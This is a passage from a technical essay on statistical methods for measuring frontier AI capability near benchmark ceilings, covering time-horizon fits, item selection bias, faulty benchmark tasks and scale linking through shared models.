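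For example, Claude Opus 4.6's published time horizons, about 12 hours at 50% success and 70 minutes at 80%, imply a slope of about 0.6. On that curve, the model would fail one-minute tasks about 2% of the time. When METR altered the record so that it had no failures on tasks under 15 minutes, the horizons became 9 hours at 50% and over 2 hours at 80%, which implies a slope of roughly 0.9. On this steeper curve, the model would fail one-minute tasks only about 0.3% of the time, so each real failure on such a task favours the shallow curve by about seven to one. The two curves cross at around five and a half hours, at a success rate of about 60%. Beyond that point, the shallow curve falls more slowly, so its 50% horizon is three hours longer. The suite has too few tasks of that length to lower the estimate.

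One remedy is to allow for random failures with what METR calls a reliability ceiling, which multiplies every predicted chance of success by 0.995. Even the easiest task then has a predicted failure rate of at least 0.5%. METR based the figure loosely on research showing that people fail trivial tasks 0.5% to 1% of the time. With the ceiling, a failure on a one-minute task favours the shallow curve by only about three to one.

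The ceiling lowered the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 only to about 11.2 hours, probably because the model failed about 2% of the easiest tasks, four times the allowance. A larger allowance would presumably lower the horizon further, and an analyst could estimate the size of the allowance from each model's failures on very short tasks.

Barry, who also wrote METR's note, tried about ten other ways of fitting the results. These included curves that allow for more failures on easy tasks, least-squares fits (which limit the penalty for any single failure), and running averages with no assumed shape. For recent models, reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. A standard curve that is too shallow would explain both changes.

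To find out which fits predict best, METR left out one family of similar tasks at a time, refitted each curve and compared its predictions with the results on the missing family. A logistic curve with one slope shared by all AI models predicted best. It puts Opus 4.6 at about 8.4 hours instead of 12. This is good but not decisive evidence for a lower estimate, because the comparison measures accuracy over the whole suite, and very long tasks are only a small part of it.

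### Errors in the human times

Errors in the human times can also bias the horizon. METR found that 80% of individual timings fall within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of 4. The longest listed times are more likely than others to be overestimates, because large upward errors move tasks toward the top of the list. A model that passes an overestimated task gets credit for a longer task than it completed.

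METR tried two corrections. Capping all human times at eight hours lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by 10 to 15%. The other correction, known as SIMEX, adds extra random error to the human times, measures how much the horizons rise, and extends that relationship backwards to estimate the horizon with no error at all. For Opus 4.6, it gave these results:

| Curve | 50% horizon as fitted | 50% horizon after correction |
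|---|---|---|
| Standard logistic | 12.0 hours | 7.6 hours |
| Logistic with reliability ceiling | 11.2 hours | 7.1 hours |
| Logistic with shared slope | 8.4 hours | 7.9 hours |
| Weibull survival curve | 11.2 hours | 6.8 hours |

The correction narrows the spread among the four curves' estimates from more than three and a half hours to about one. This agreement makes a value near 7 or 8 hours more credible, but all four estimates depend on the same assumptions about the errors. METR could not rule out a true reduction anywhere from 0 to 60%. The correction made no substantial difference to the 50% horizon for models before Opus 4.5, so the bias is another problem specific to the top of the scale.

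All these values lie within the wide published interval for Opus 4.6, which reflects what METR still regards as the largest source of uncertainty, the choice of tasks. But the interval extends mostly above the central estimate of 12 hours, while most of the alternative analyses lower that estimate. A reader who saw only the interval would probably guess that 12 hours was more likely too low than too high.

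### What to report

For a score near the ceiling, a report should first give the lower limit on ability, with its confidence level, because this limit depends least on added assumptions. The interval should come next. If the data provide no upper limit, the report should leave that end open or name the prior or clipping rule used to set one. A single best estimate is useful only alongside the estimates that other reasonable methods would give.

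For the 20-item example, a report in this form would state with 95% confidence that the ability is at least 1.8, and note that the data give no upper limit. It would add that the most probable value is 2.1 if the prior has a standard deviation of 1, and 3.8 if the standard deviation is 3. For Opus 4.6, it would give a time horizon of at least 5.3 hours, the lower end of METR's 95% interval, and central estimates from about 7 to 12 hours, depending on the curve and on how human times are treated. It would also warn that a few long tasks determine the interval's upper end of 66 hours.

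An ECI value for a model with perfect scores should be reported with the number of its benchmark scores that lie between 0.1 and 0.9, the number at 100%, and the ECI values that result from clipping scores at 0.99 and at 0.9999 instead of 0.999. If the model's lead over its predecessor changes by several points between clipping at 0.99 and at 0.9999, a forecaster should not use the size of that lead to judge whether progress has sped up.

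## Choosing harder tasks for the top of the scale

Setting an upper limit on the strongest models' abilities requires a test with tasks they fail, because no prior or curve can supply those failures. The test needs some items that the best current model fails about half the time, because those measure that model's ability most precisely. It needs others hard enough to measure the models of the next year or so. It also needs items easy enough for several existing models to score above the floor, because a test on which they all score 0% can't be linked to the old scale.

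### Packing items together or spreading them out

A test writer limited to 100 items could give them all the same difficulty or spread them over a range. In the table below, the best current model has an ability of 0 and every item has a slope of 1. All the items in the packed test have a difficulty of 0, while those in the spread test are evenly spaced from −2 to 6. The standard errors are calculated with the information formula.

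| Ability of the model | Packed: expected score | Packed: standard error | Spread: expected score | Spread: standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 12% | 0.31 | 9% | 0.40 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.20 | 27% | 0.30 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.31 | 50% | 0.29 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.75 | 73% | 0.30 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 2.0 | 91% | 0.40 |

For the current model, the packed test is as precise as a spread test with about 230 items. The packed test and the 100-item spread test are equally precise at an ability of about 1.8, and above that the packed test soon becomes much less precise. At an ability of 4, it would need about 620 items to match the spread test.

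Models can cover that distance quickly. GPT-5 Pro set a record of 13% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. GPT-5.2 Pro raised it to 31% in January 2026, and by June Claude Fable 5 had reached 88% on a corrected version. The log-odds rose by almost four units in less than a year, although part of the rise came from the corrections. For a scale meant to support forecasts, the spread test is the better choice.

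Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, argue more formally for spreading items across difficulties. They prove that an even spread is the safest choice when nobody knows at which difficulties two models will differ. They also prove that a test can miss an improvement confined to a gap between its items, however often the models repeat the test. In 8 of the 25 benchmarks they examined, the largest gap covered at least a tenth of the difficulty range. In AIME24, a set of 30 competition problems, the five largest gaps together covered half the range. The proofs allow for improvements that begin and end abruptly at particular difficulties. Under the item response formula, a more able model also does a little better on the items on either side of a gap, so small gaps matter less.

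To fill gaps in difficulty, Sun and colleagues built BenchFill, which uses a language model to rewrite existing items to a chosen difficulty. Models whose abilities are already on the scale attempt each new version, and the software estimates its difficulty while holding those abilities fixed. Adding three new items per benchmark reduced the total size of the three largest gaps by an average of 33%, close to the 35% that perfectly placed items would achieve.

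Model results can place a new item on the scale within the existing range, where some models pass it and some fail. Above that range, every model fails, so the results give only a lower limit on the item's difficulty. A test writer can still include such items, but their exact positions will remain unknown until a model passes them.

### The selection trap

Running the best model on many candidate tasks and keeping those it fails is an easy way to find hard tasks, but it can make the selected tasks look harder than they are. Suppose each of 100 candidates has a true pass rate of 30%, and the test writer keeps only the tasks that the model fails in both of two trial runs. The chance of two failures is 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%, so about 49 tasks remain, with an observed pass rate of 0%. These tasks are no harder than the rejected ones, and the model will pass about 30% of them on fresh runs.

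The error is large on an ability scale. These tasks are 0.85 units above the model's ability, but an analyst who treated the 98 failures as ordinary data would conclude, with 95% confidence, that the tasks were at least 3.5 units above it. If the test writer published 0% as the model's score, a successor with the same ability would score 30% and appear much more capable.

Filtering does help when the candidates differ in difficulty. If half of them had a true pass rate of 60% and half had 5%, the same filter would keep about 8 of the easier tasks and 45 of the harder ones. The average true pass rate would fall from 32.5% to about 13%, but the remaining tasks would still be easier than they appeared in the trial runs.

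A single failed run on a FrontierMath problem proves little. According to Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*, models had together solved 13 of the 48 problems before GPT-5.2 Pro's record run. GPT-5.2 Pro solved four new problems but failed two of the 13 that earlier models had solved.

The remedy is to use the trial runs only to choose tasks, then calibrate on new runs. With four new runs on each of the 49 tasks, the analyst would have 196 results that were not used to choose the tasks. BenchFill needs the same check because it picks the version whose estimated difficulty happens to be nearest the target.

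Filtering for tasks that one model fails can select for that model's particular weaknesses, and fresh runs do not correct this bias. Suppose models A and B each reliably pass half the candidate tasks, and which tasks A passes is unrelated to which tasks B passes. On the tasks that A fails, A will score 0% every time and B about 50%, although they are equally able overall. This bias is a realistic concern because repeated runs of one task usually give the same result. A test writer can reduce it by filtering with several models from different developers, or with a model that will not appear in the comparison.

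### Faulty tasks and the false ceiling

Filtering for tasks that models fail also selects broken tasks, because every model fails those, and a stricter filter raises their share. If 5 of the 100 candidates are broken and the other 95 have a pass rate of 30%, broken tasks make up about 10% of what remains after two failed runs, 24% after five, and 65% after ten.

SWE-bench Verified became the best-known example. Each of its 500 tasks asks a model to fix a reported bug in one of 12 open-source Python projects, and hidden tests check the fix. Three experts reviewed every task before the benchmark's release in 2024. In the six months to early 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%, which raised the question of whether the models or the tasks were limiting progress. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138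 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they reported.

The engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of the audited tasks. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details of one specific solution. For example, one set of tests imports a function by a name that the task description never mentions, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. In 18.8%, the tests checked for things that the description did not mention, such as fixes for two other bugs that the original programmer had fixed at the same time. The remaining 5.1% had other problems.

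These percentages imply that about 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark, were faulty. If no model could pass them legitimately, the highest legitimate score would be 83.6%, less than three points above the record of 80.9%. The record would rise to about 97% if only the sound tasks were counted. The benchmark may therefore have had almost no room left to measure improvement, although about a fifth of its range appeared to remain.

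Some models got past the false ceiling by recalling training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one case its reasoning drew on the release notes of a later version of the software. OpenAI also got GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to reproduce fixes or task descriptions that were evidently in their training data. Passing a faulty task may therefore be evidence that a model was trained on the answer. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels it "Flawed".

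FrontierMath had a similar problem, even though expert mathematicians had written and vetted it. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reports that in May 2026 an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of its problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) reports that, after human review, Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, which together made up 42% of the total. These included 19 of the 50 Tier 4 problems. If correct answers to the original versions of all 19 were marked wrong, no model could have scored above 62% on that tier. Digital Applied (2026) reports that Epoch AI found the corrections raised scores across the board and left the rankings similar, which is consistent with a false ceiling.

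A review of tasks that strong models fail could go like this:

1. Run several strong models repeatedly and list the tasks that they mostly fail, along with any that weaker models pass more often than stronger ones.
2. Put the task's own reference solution through the checker. If it fails, the task or its software is broken.
3. Give the description, the checker and some failed answers to experts who did not write the task, without telling them which models produced the answers. Ask whether the description alone justifies everything the checker demands.
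4. Have other experts confirm each fault. An AI model can do the first pass, but it will raise some false alarms.
5. Correct or remove the task, rerun all the models, and give the test a new version number.
6. Review a random sample of passed tasks in the same way.

The last step matters because a review of failures can find only the faults that lower scores, so it misses leaked answers and lax checkers, which raise them. The review also takes a lot of work. Reviewing each of 138 tasks six times requires at least 828 expert reviews, not counting the time to correct the tasks.

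### Comparing the sources of harder items

Four recent tests show how much the available sources differ in the room they leave for stronger models.

| Test | What a model does | Best score | Room left |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2) | answers research-level questions written by mathematicians | 88% (Claude Fable 5, June 2026) | little |
| First Proof, third batch | proves ten research results with known proofs | 9 of 10 (ProofCouncil, October 2026) | almost none |
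| MirrorCode | rebuilds entire programs | 56% (Claude Opus 4.7, June 2026) | substantial in June |
| FrontierMath Erdős | settles open mathematical problems | 3% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) | nearly all |

**Expert-written questions.** Most of FrontierMath's cost comes from writing and checking the problems. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours to solve, and the hardest take days. Scoring costs little, because the model submits a short Python function and a program checks the answer it returns. But expert judgement of difficulty is a poor substitute for calibration. Tier 4 was supposed to be much harder than Tiers 1–3, yet The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Fable 5 scored 87% on the lower tiers and 88% on Tier 4.

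Hard items from a single field can also change what the top of a general scale measures. Epoch AI gives the example of a model that does as well on mathematics benchmarks as expected at an ECI of 160, but whose weaker results on other benchmarks lower its ECI to 155. If all the new items came from mathematics, the scale would overstate such a model's general ability. Also adding hard software tasks would guard against this.

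**Open research problems.** No model can have memorised the solution to a problem that nobody has solved, and there is no limit to how hard such a problem can be. FrontierMath Erdős contains 68 of the 652 unsolved problems associated with Paul Erdős, chosen by the mathematician Thomas Bloom for their interest and difficulty. Models write their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Each attempt is limited to $300 and 72 hours, and a full run of one model costs about $20,000. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved two problems and four other strong models solved none. The test therefore leaves plenty of room to measure improvement in future models, but almost none of its problems can link it to the existing scale, because current models solve so few.

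A model may fail this test even when it can do the mathematics, because formal proofs can be very long. An OpenAI model's 18-page proof of another Erdős result grew to 1.2 million lines when written in Lean. Results also depend on budget. In further attempts with larger budgets, Astra solved three more of the 68 problems, and each solution cost more than $300. An item's difficulty is therefore well defined only for a given budget and set of tools.

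An open problem also stops being a fair test for models trained after its solution appears. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October, many of them in a single release by OpenAI. When a newer model may have trained on a solution, Epoch AI suggests dropping that problem and comparing all models on the rest. This brings back the selection trap, because it would remove both problems that Astra solved in its scored run and so reduce Astra's score to 0% by construction. An analyst should instead keep the old results on the dropped problems when estimating Astra's ability, and leave out only the newer model's results on them.

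Epoch AI has a separate collection of open problems, each with its own checking program. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* estimates that between 10% and 40% of them have no solution that the checker could accept, which would put the maximum possible score between 60% and 90%. Epoch AI retires each problem once someone solves it and publishes no percentage scores. The collection is a good record of milestones, but a problem retired after its first solution can't supply the repeated passes and failures that calibration needs.

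Company announcements are harder still to use. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) calls them "a numerator without a denominator", because outsiders don't know how many problems the company tried. That number is sometimes public. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that an OpenAI model produced 372 results from about 4,000 problems, or 9%. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas and colleagues, 2026) reports that another system succeeded on 9 of 353 Erdős problems and 44 of 492 conjectures about integer sequences. Even these rates are weak evidence of which system is stronger, since each comes from a different pool of problems.

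First Proof avoids some of these difficulties by using research problems with known proofs of at most 12 pages. Thirty experts spent two days grading its third batch of ten problems. First Proof (2026) reports seven correct answers from GPT-6 Astra, for $36, and nine from ProofCouncil, a system built on Astra, for $1,888. The gap again shows that a score depends on the tools and budget as well as the model. With so few problems, Astra's result is compatible with a true pass rate anywhere from 35% to 93%. Each problem in the batch was also solved by at least one system.

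In MirrorCode, which Epoch AI developed with METR, a model has to recreate a program without seeing its source code, though it can run the original and read its documentation. The new program must produce exactly the same output as the original on hundreds or thousands of tests, about a third of which are hidden from the model. The original program serves as the specification, and people don't need to judge the result. But running the test can be slow and expensive. One attempt at one of the largest programs took 19 days and cost $2,600, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

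The all-or-nothing rule makes these items steep. If a model's code had a 99.9% chance of passing each of 1,000 independent tests, it would pass them all only 37% of the time, but at 99.99% per test this would rise to 90%. The score therefore depends on thoroughness as well as the ability to plan a large program. The tasks also cover only work with an exact specification, which much software work lacks. Memorisation may help, since models have probably seen many of the original programs in training. But Epoch AI found that models rebuilt some programs they showed no sign of having memorised, and failed on others they seemed to remember.

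**Open-ended scores.** Some tasks have no highest mark, such as making a program run faster or earning money in a simulated business. A single task of this kind can separate models over a wide range of ability, and a computer can often do the scoring. But equal changes in score may not reflect equal changes in ability, and neither may equal ratios. Going from $1,000 to $2,000 may not take as much extra ability as going from $10,000 to $20,000. An analyst can turn the score into several pass-or-fail items, such as earning at least $1,000, $3,000 or $10,000, and calibrate each threshold. Thresholds that no model has reached remain uncalibrated. Results at different thresholds also come from the same run, so they are not independent evidence. And a model can become very good at one simulated business without improving much at anything else.

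**Head-to-head contests.** Two models can also play a game against each other, or a judge can pick the better of their answers to the same request. The usual statistical model for contests is the item response formula with the opponent's ability in place of the item's difficulty, so the test gets harder as the opponents improve. One hundred games against an equal opponent of known ability give a standard error of 0.20, the same as 100 items that a model passes half the time. If a new model wins every game, the results still set no upper limit on its ability, so it needs opponents close to its own strength.

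Games with clear rules are easy to score. When people vote on answers, the result partly measures what voters like and can notice, and errors they miss don't lower the model's score. The Epoch Capabilities Index leaves out contests such as WebDev Arena, in which users compare web pages built by two models, because Epoch AI requires scores between 0 and 1 and contest ratings have no such limits. A win rate against one fixed opponent would meet that requirement, but every model that always beat that opponent would get the same top score.

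## Linking a new benchmark through the few models that took both

A new test starts with its own arbitrary zero point and unit, so an ability of 2 on it could lie anywhere on the old scale. To link the two scales, an analyst needs something that both tests share. Winsteps' *Equating and linking tests*, a guide for users of a psychometrics program, lists four possibilities: the same items, the same people, groups of people with the same distribution of ability, or items with similar content.

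Examiners usually link two educational tests by putting a few old questions into the new test and comparing how the two groups of pupils do on them. *Scaling, Equating, and Linking* (Moses, 2025) traces this practice to the SAT, the American university admissions test, which adopted it in 1941. Few pupils take both tests in full, because they would tire and would learn from the first. AI models have neither problem, and AI benchmarks seldom share items, so benchmarks are usually linked through the models that took both, called link models. Good link models are scarce because older models fail almost everything on a test hard enough to extend the scale, and the models that do score on it pass almost everything on the old one.

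### Converting abilities from one scale to the other

The standard method treats the conversion as a straight line:

θ_old = A·θ_new + B

A converts the unit and B shifts the zero point. Take three link models with these invented abilities:

| Link model | Ability on the old scale | Ability on the new scale |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 2.5 | −1 |
| Middle | 3.0 | 0 |
| Strongest | 3.5 | 1 |

The calculation has five steps:

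1. Calibrate the old test on all the models that took it, which gives the link models' old abilities.
2. Calibrate the new test separately, with its own zero point and unit, which gives their new abilities.
3. Divide the standard deviation of the old abilities by that of the new ones to get A. Here it is 0.5/1.0, or 0.5.
4. Subtract A times the average new ability from the average old ability to get B. Here it is 3.0 − 0.5 × 0, or 3.0.
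5. Convert everything else on the new test. A model with a new ability of 4 moves to 0.5 × 4 + 3.0 = 5.0 on the old scale. An item with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 1 gets a difficulty of 4.0 and a slope of 2, because slopes are divided by A.

Both constants are estimates, and their errors carry over into every converted number. In *Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks*, Jewsbury, Nydick and colleagues (2026) account for this by repeating the conversion. Each time, they take one plausible set of values from each Bayesian calibration, solve for A and B, and convert that set with those constants. The spread of the converted values then includes the linking error. It also accounts for errors in A and B coming partly from the same results as the errors in the items. Adding a separate allowance for linking at the end would miss this connection.

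Jewsbury and colleagues at Duolingo link separate calibrations through shared items, but the same procedure works with link models. Using a year of data from the company's English test, they calibrated each quarter separately, linked the results, and compared them with a single fit to all the data. The item difficulties from the two methods correlated at 0.998. Each quarter had hundreds of thousands of test-takers, so separate calibration evidently loses little when data are plentiful, but an AI benchmark may have only three link models.

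### How precisely link models fix the shift

The shift B is the easier constant to estimate. Suppose each test has 100 equally difficult items with a slope of 1, and that the two units are known to be equal, so A is 1. A link model that passes 95% of the old items and 10% of the new ones is 2.9 units above the old items and 2.2 below the new ones, so the tests are 5.1 units apart.

The standard-error formula gives the model's ability an error of 0.46 on the old test and 0.33 on the new one. These errors are independent, so the estimate of B from this one model has an error of √(0.46² + 0.33²), or ±0.57. Three independent link models with the same scores would reduce it to ±0.33. If the models had scored 50% on both tests, the error would be ±0.28 with one model and ±0.16 with three, but then the new test would be no harder than the old one.

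On a benchmark with a slope of 0.2 per ECI point, an error of 0.57 corresponds to nearly 3 ECI points, or more than half a doubling of METR's time horizon at the rate observed when the index was launched.

Adding items to the new benchmark barely reduces the linking error, because most of that error comes from the old test. With 1,000 new items instead of 100, the error from one link model would fall only from 0.57 to 0.47, and with an unlimited number it would still be 0.46. The error from the old test shrinks only with more link models or with link models that score further from 100% on it.

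The most informative link model lies halfway between the two tests in difficulty, so that it is as far from the old test's ceiling as from the new test's floor. Even with such models, precision depends mainly on how far apart the tests are:

| Gap between the tests | Best link model's scores (old, new) | Error in B from one model | Error in B from three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50%, 50% | ±0.28 | ±0.16 |
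| 2 | 73%, 27% | ±0.32 | ±0.18 |
| 4 | 88%, 12% | ±0.44 | ±0.25 |
| 6 | 95%, 5% | ±0.67 | ±0.38 |
| 8 | 98%, 2% | ±1.06 | ±0.61 |

All these figures assume that the items' difficulties are known exactly. For a new benchmark, the difficulties are usually estimated from the same few models, which adds further error.

An error in B shifts every model measured only on the new test by the same amount. The gaps between those models stay correct, but the gaps between them and the older models are wrong. A forecaster would see a sudden jump or stall where the new test replaced the old one, and could easily mistake it for a change in the pace of progress.

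### Why the unit is harder to fix

The unit A depends on the distances between link models. Link models near the old test's ceiling all have similar scores, so chance errors can change A substantially. In the three-model example, the old abilities span 1.0 and the new ones span 2.0, so A is 0.5. If chance errors stretched the old span to 1.8, A would be 0.9, and every distance converted from the new test to the old scale would be 1.8 times too long. The model with a new ability of 4 would then land at 6.6 instead of 5.0, and its lead over the strongest link model would be 2.7 instead of 1.5.

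An error of that size would not be unusual. If the old test has 100 items with a difficulty of 0, the weakest link model should pass about 92 of them and the strongest about 97. The standard error of the estimated distance between their abilities is 0.70, so an overestimate of 0.8 is only slightly more than one standard error. About one time in twenty, the strongest model would pass fewer old items than the weakest.

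Random errors also tend to make A too low. They spread out the ability estimates, especially on the old test, where the link models are close to the ceiling. In this example, they would on average roughly double the variance of the old abilities while hardly changing that of the new ones, which pushes A towards 0.7. An uncorrected calculation therefore tends to exaggerate the distances between the strongest models. An analyst can reduce this bias by subtracting the expected error variance from each observed variance before calculating A.

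The error in A also matters more the further a model's ability is from the link models' average, and forecasters care most about models far above that average. In the example, the converted value is uncertain by about ±0.3 at the average and by about ±1.5 for the model 4 new units above it, where almost all of the uncertainty comes from A.

One option is to fix A at 1, which assumes that the new items would have the same slopes as the old ones on a common scale. This makes the conversion much more stable, but in the three-model example it would double every distance on the new test. A report that uses this assumption should also give the results for a few other values of A.

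### When old and new results conflict

An analyst can also fit all the results at once, as Epoch AI does for the ECI, instead of calibrating the tests separately. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) extends this approach to mixtures of pass-or-fail results and fractional scores when only some of the models took both sets. A third option is to hold the old item values fixed and estimate only the new ones. *Growing Pains*, by Habba, Itzhak and colleagues, does this for language models, first calibrating a base collection that includes MMLU and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and then adding each later dataset.

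In a University of Iowa research report from the 2000s, Lee and Ban compared the three approaches on simulated exam results. The simulations included cases where the groups of test-takers were not equivalent, although the design assumed they were, and all three approaches generally performed reasonably well. The approaches give different results when an old item's difficulty has changed.

Suppose the old scale consists of two equally weighted benchmarks, X at 0 and Y at 2, and that A is 1. Developers have since trained models on material close to Y, so for new models Y is only 1 unit harder than X. A link model with a true ability of 3 passes half the items on a new benchmark, so that benchmark belongs at 3.

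With the old values fixed, the link model's results on X imply an ability of 3 and its results on Y imply 4. Its estimated ability is 3.5, which places the new benchmark at 3.5 too, half a unit too high. The published values don't change, but the error carries over to every benchmark added later. *Equating/Linking with Anchors* explains that no amount of new data can change values fixed this way.

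A joint fit is a compromise between the old and new results. If it weighs them equally, Y moves to 1.5 and the new benchmark to 3.25. These values are closer to the truth, but an old model known only from its results on Y loses half a unit, even though the training material never affected it. People who follow the index would see past scores change.

Separate calibration also gives 3.5 if the analyst uses X and Y together. Its advantage is that the analyst can compute the shift from each benchmark separately, get 3 from X and 4 from Y, and investigate the difference. Jewsbury and colleagues point out that reusing old item values assumes every item has kept its difficulty, whereas a conversion fitted to a group of shared items assumes only that the group has kept its difficulty on average. They also remove the worst-fitting tenth of the shared items and refit, up to five times. With three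 link models there is little to remove, but the analyst can calculate B three times in a few minutes, leaving out a different model each time, to check whether one model is responsible for the result.

For a new AI benchmark, the safest course is probably to calibrate separately first, look for conflicts, remove or correct their causes, and only then run a joint fit for the published numbers.

### Why three link models may count as one

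The ±0.33 for three link models assumes that their errors are independent. Models from one developer share training data and methods, and their strengths differ from those of other developers' models. Claude models, for example, tend to beat their predicted scores on SWE-bench Verified. If all the link models for a new coding test were Claude models, the test would look easier than it is, and other developers' models would later get too little credit for passing it.

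Suppose each link model does better or worse on the new test than on the old one, typically by 0.5 units, and adding items would not average out this deviation. If the deviations are independent, three models give an error in B of ±0.44. If all three come from one developer and share the same deviation, the error is ±0.60, slightly worse than the ±0.57 from a single model with no such deviation. With twenty models from that developer, the error would still be ±0.52. So if models share deviations only within a developer, three link models from three developers estimate B more precisely than twenty from one.

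Old benchmarks have been public for longer, so link models are more likely to have seen their answers. Leaked answers raise a model's old ability estimate, and B with it. If a model that would pass 90% of the old items without leaked answers passes 95% with them, its estimate rises by 0.75. The same five percentage points would add only 0.2 for a model at 50%. Wrong answer keys lower the estimate. If 5 of the 100 old items are faulty and a model passes 99% of the sound ones, its score of 94% makes its estimate 1.8 units too low. Close to the ceiling, a few leaked or faulty items can cause more error than sampling does.

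Different testing conditions are harder to correct for. Equating, the strongest form of linking, makes scores from two tests interchangeable. According to Moses, it requires, among other things, that the tests measure the same thing, be equally and highly reliable, and be given under the same conditions, including timing, instructions and permitted aids. When the tests differ, linking can be expected to give only weaker results, and the conversion may depend on which group of test-takers' scores were used to compute it. Benchmarks fail several of these requirements. One may require a single short answer, while another lets the model use a computer, a web browser and millions of tokens.

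Such differences can be as large as the gaps that linking is supposed to measure. GPT-6 Astra scored seven out of ten on First Proof, and ProofCouncil, a system built on it, scored nine. These scores are 1.35 apart in log-odds, though the figure is rough because there are only ten problems. If extra tools on the new test helped every model equally, B would absorb the effect. But if newer models gain more from the tools than the link models did, their estimated abilities will include the extra gain. Each link model's name should therefore include its settings, and its results on the two tests should come from the same settings wherever possible.

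### How Ho and colleagues stitched 38 benchmarks together

The ECI's forerunner used a joint fit in which each benchmark counted as one item. Ho and colleagues kept only models with scores on at least four benchmarks, so that each model linked several benchmarks. They took five benchmarks from Epoch AI's own evaluations, which use a consistent setup, and the other 33 from outside sources, whose setups are often inconsistent. Where a model had several scores from different setups, they used the highest. They left out systems built specially for one benchmark, because these rarely have scores on others and the fit would overstate their general capability.

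When whole benchmarks are the items, each new benchmark needs a difficulty and a slope, and both must be estimated from the link models' scores. An invented example on the ECI scale shows how uncertain these estimates can be. Model F has an ECI of 150 and scores 5% on a new benchmark. Model G has an ECI of 160, and the table shows the results for three possible Model G scores. The last column gives the implied ECI of a later model that scores 80%.

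| Score of model G | Slope | Difficulty of the benchmark | ECI of a model scoring 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14% | 0.11 | 176 | 188 |
| 18% | 0.14 | 171 | 180 |
| 22% | 0.17 | 168 | 176 |

A change of four percentage points in G's score, about the scatter in real benchmark scores, changes the later model's estimated ability by 4 to 8 points. The slope here serves the same purpose as the unit A, and the two low scores hardly determine it.

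Ho and colleagues think their fit probably overestimates the difficulty of the hardest benchmarks, because most models score near zero on them and few results come from the steep part of the curve. If so, the first models to do well on those benchmarks are also rated too capable until enough other results correct the difficulty estimates.

They tested the method in several ways:

- **Overlap.** Admitting models with scores on fewer benchmarks gave similar abilities, but more models landed implausibly high or low.
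- **Anchor.** Using a different benchmark to set the zero point and unit changed the estimates only slightly.
- **Choice of benchmarks.** They dropped benchmarks at random 100 times. The annual gain of the best models had a median of 0.54 units, against 0.55 with all benchmarks, and 95% of the results lay between 0.43 and 0.64.
- **Optimisation by developers.** They compared recent benchmarks that leading developers report in their announcements with ones that they do not. Models' abilities were 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, or about two and a half months of progress. A difference that size could easily arise by chance.
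- **Shape of the curve.** A straight line cut off at 0% and 100% fitted the scores about as well as the S-shaped curve, with an R² of 0.868 against 0.864.
- **Older data.** Adding about 100 scores from before 2023 lowered the annual gain to 0.42 units. Progress may really have been slower then, but these results are sparse and connect poorly with the rest.

The first three results support the scale where benchmark scores are plentiful, but they are weaker evidence about its top end. Dropping some of 38 benchmarks at random usually leaves plenty of other connections between older models, and a trend fitted over several years can stay steady while the newest models' estimated abilities change a lot. A more demanding test would remove, one at a time, the few models that connect the newest benchmarks to the rest. The two curves also fit similarly well but assign different abilities to a link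 model at 98%, because the straight line reaches 100% at a definite ability and the S-shaped curve never quite does.

Ho and colleagues acknowledge that the joint fit would also count a benchmark's results twice if the benchmark were split into two similar halves, even though the split adds no evidence. A developer that publishes results on five closely related coding tests therefore influences the link more than one that publishes results on a single large test with the same items.

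### Linking with thousands of models

Linking through shared test-takers can work very well. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) used it in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* because fitting thousands of items at once takes too much computing. They divided each of five benchmarks into between 6 and 50 parts of at least 100 items, calibrated each part separately, and joined the parts with the mean and standard deviation method described above. Every model had answered every item, so all the models, between 3,467 and 4,680 per benchmark, served as link models.

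If estimating the shift from one link model leaves a chance error of ±0.28, estimating it from 3,467 independent ones would leave about ±0.005. The actual error is probably larger because many of the models are related. In one of the tests, for example, 321 of the 3,617 models belonged to the Mixtral family.

A new frontier benchmark has none of these advantages. It has perhaps three to ten usable link models, and the strongest score near the old test's ceiling. Li and colleagues joined parts of the same benchmark, which test similar skills and which the models took under similar conditions. They also discarded any item that models passed more than 95% of the time, but the link models for a frontier benchmark pass most of the old test's items at that rate. Nor did Li and colleagues have to extend the scale upwards.

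One of their experiments comes closer to the frontier problem. They calibrated ARC, a set of school science questions, on 2,998 models released before May 2024 and used the resulting item values to estimate the ability of 322 later ones. The average error in ability was 30% to 50% larger than with a random split of models. The item values remained usable but were noticeably less accurate for newer models, even after calibration on thousands of older ones.

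### How errors add up over a chain of tests

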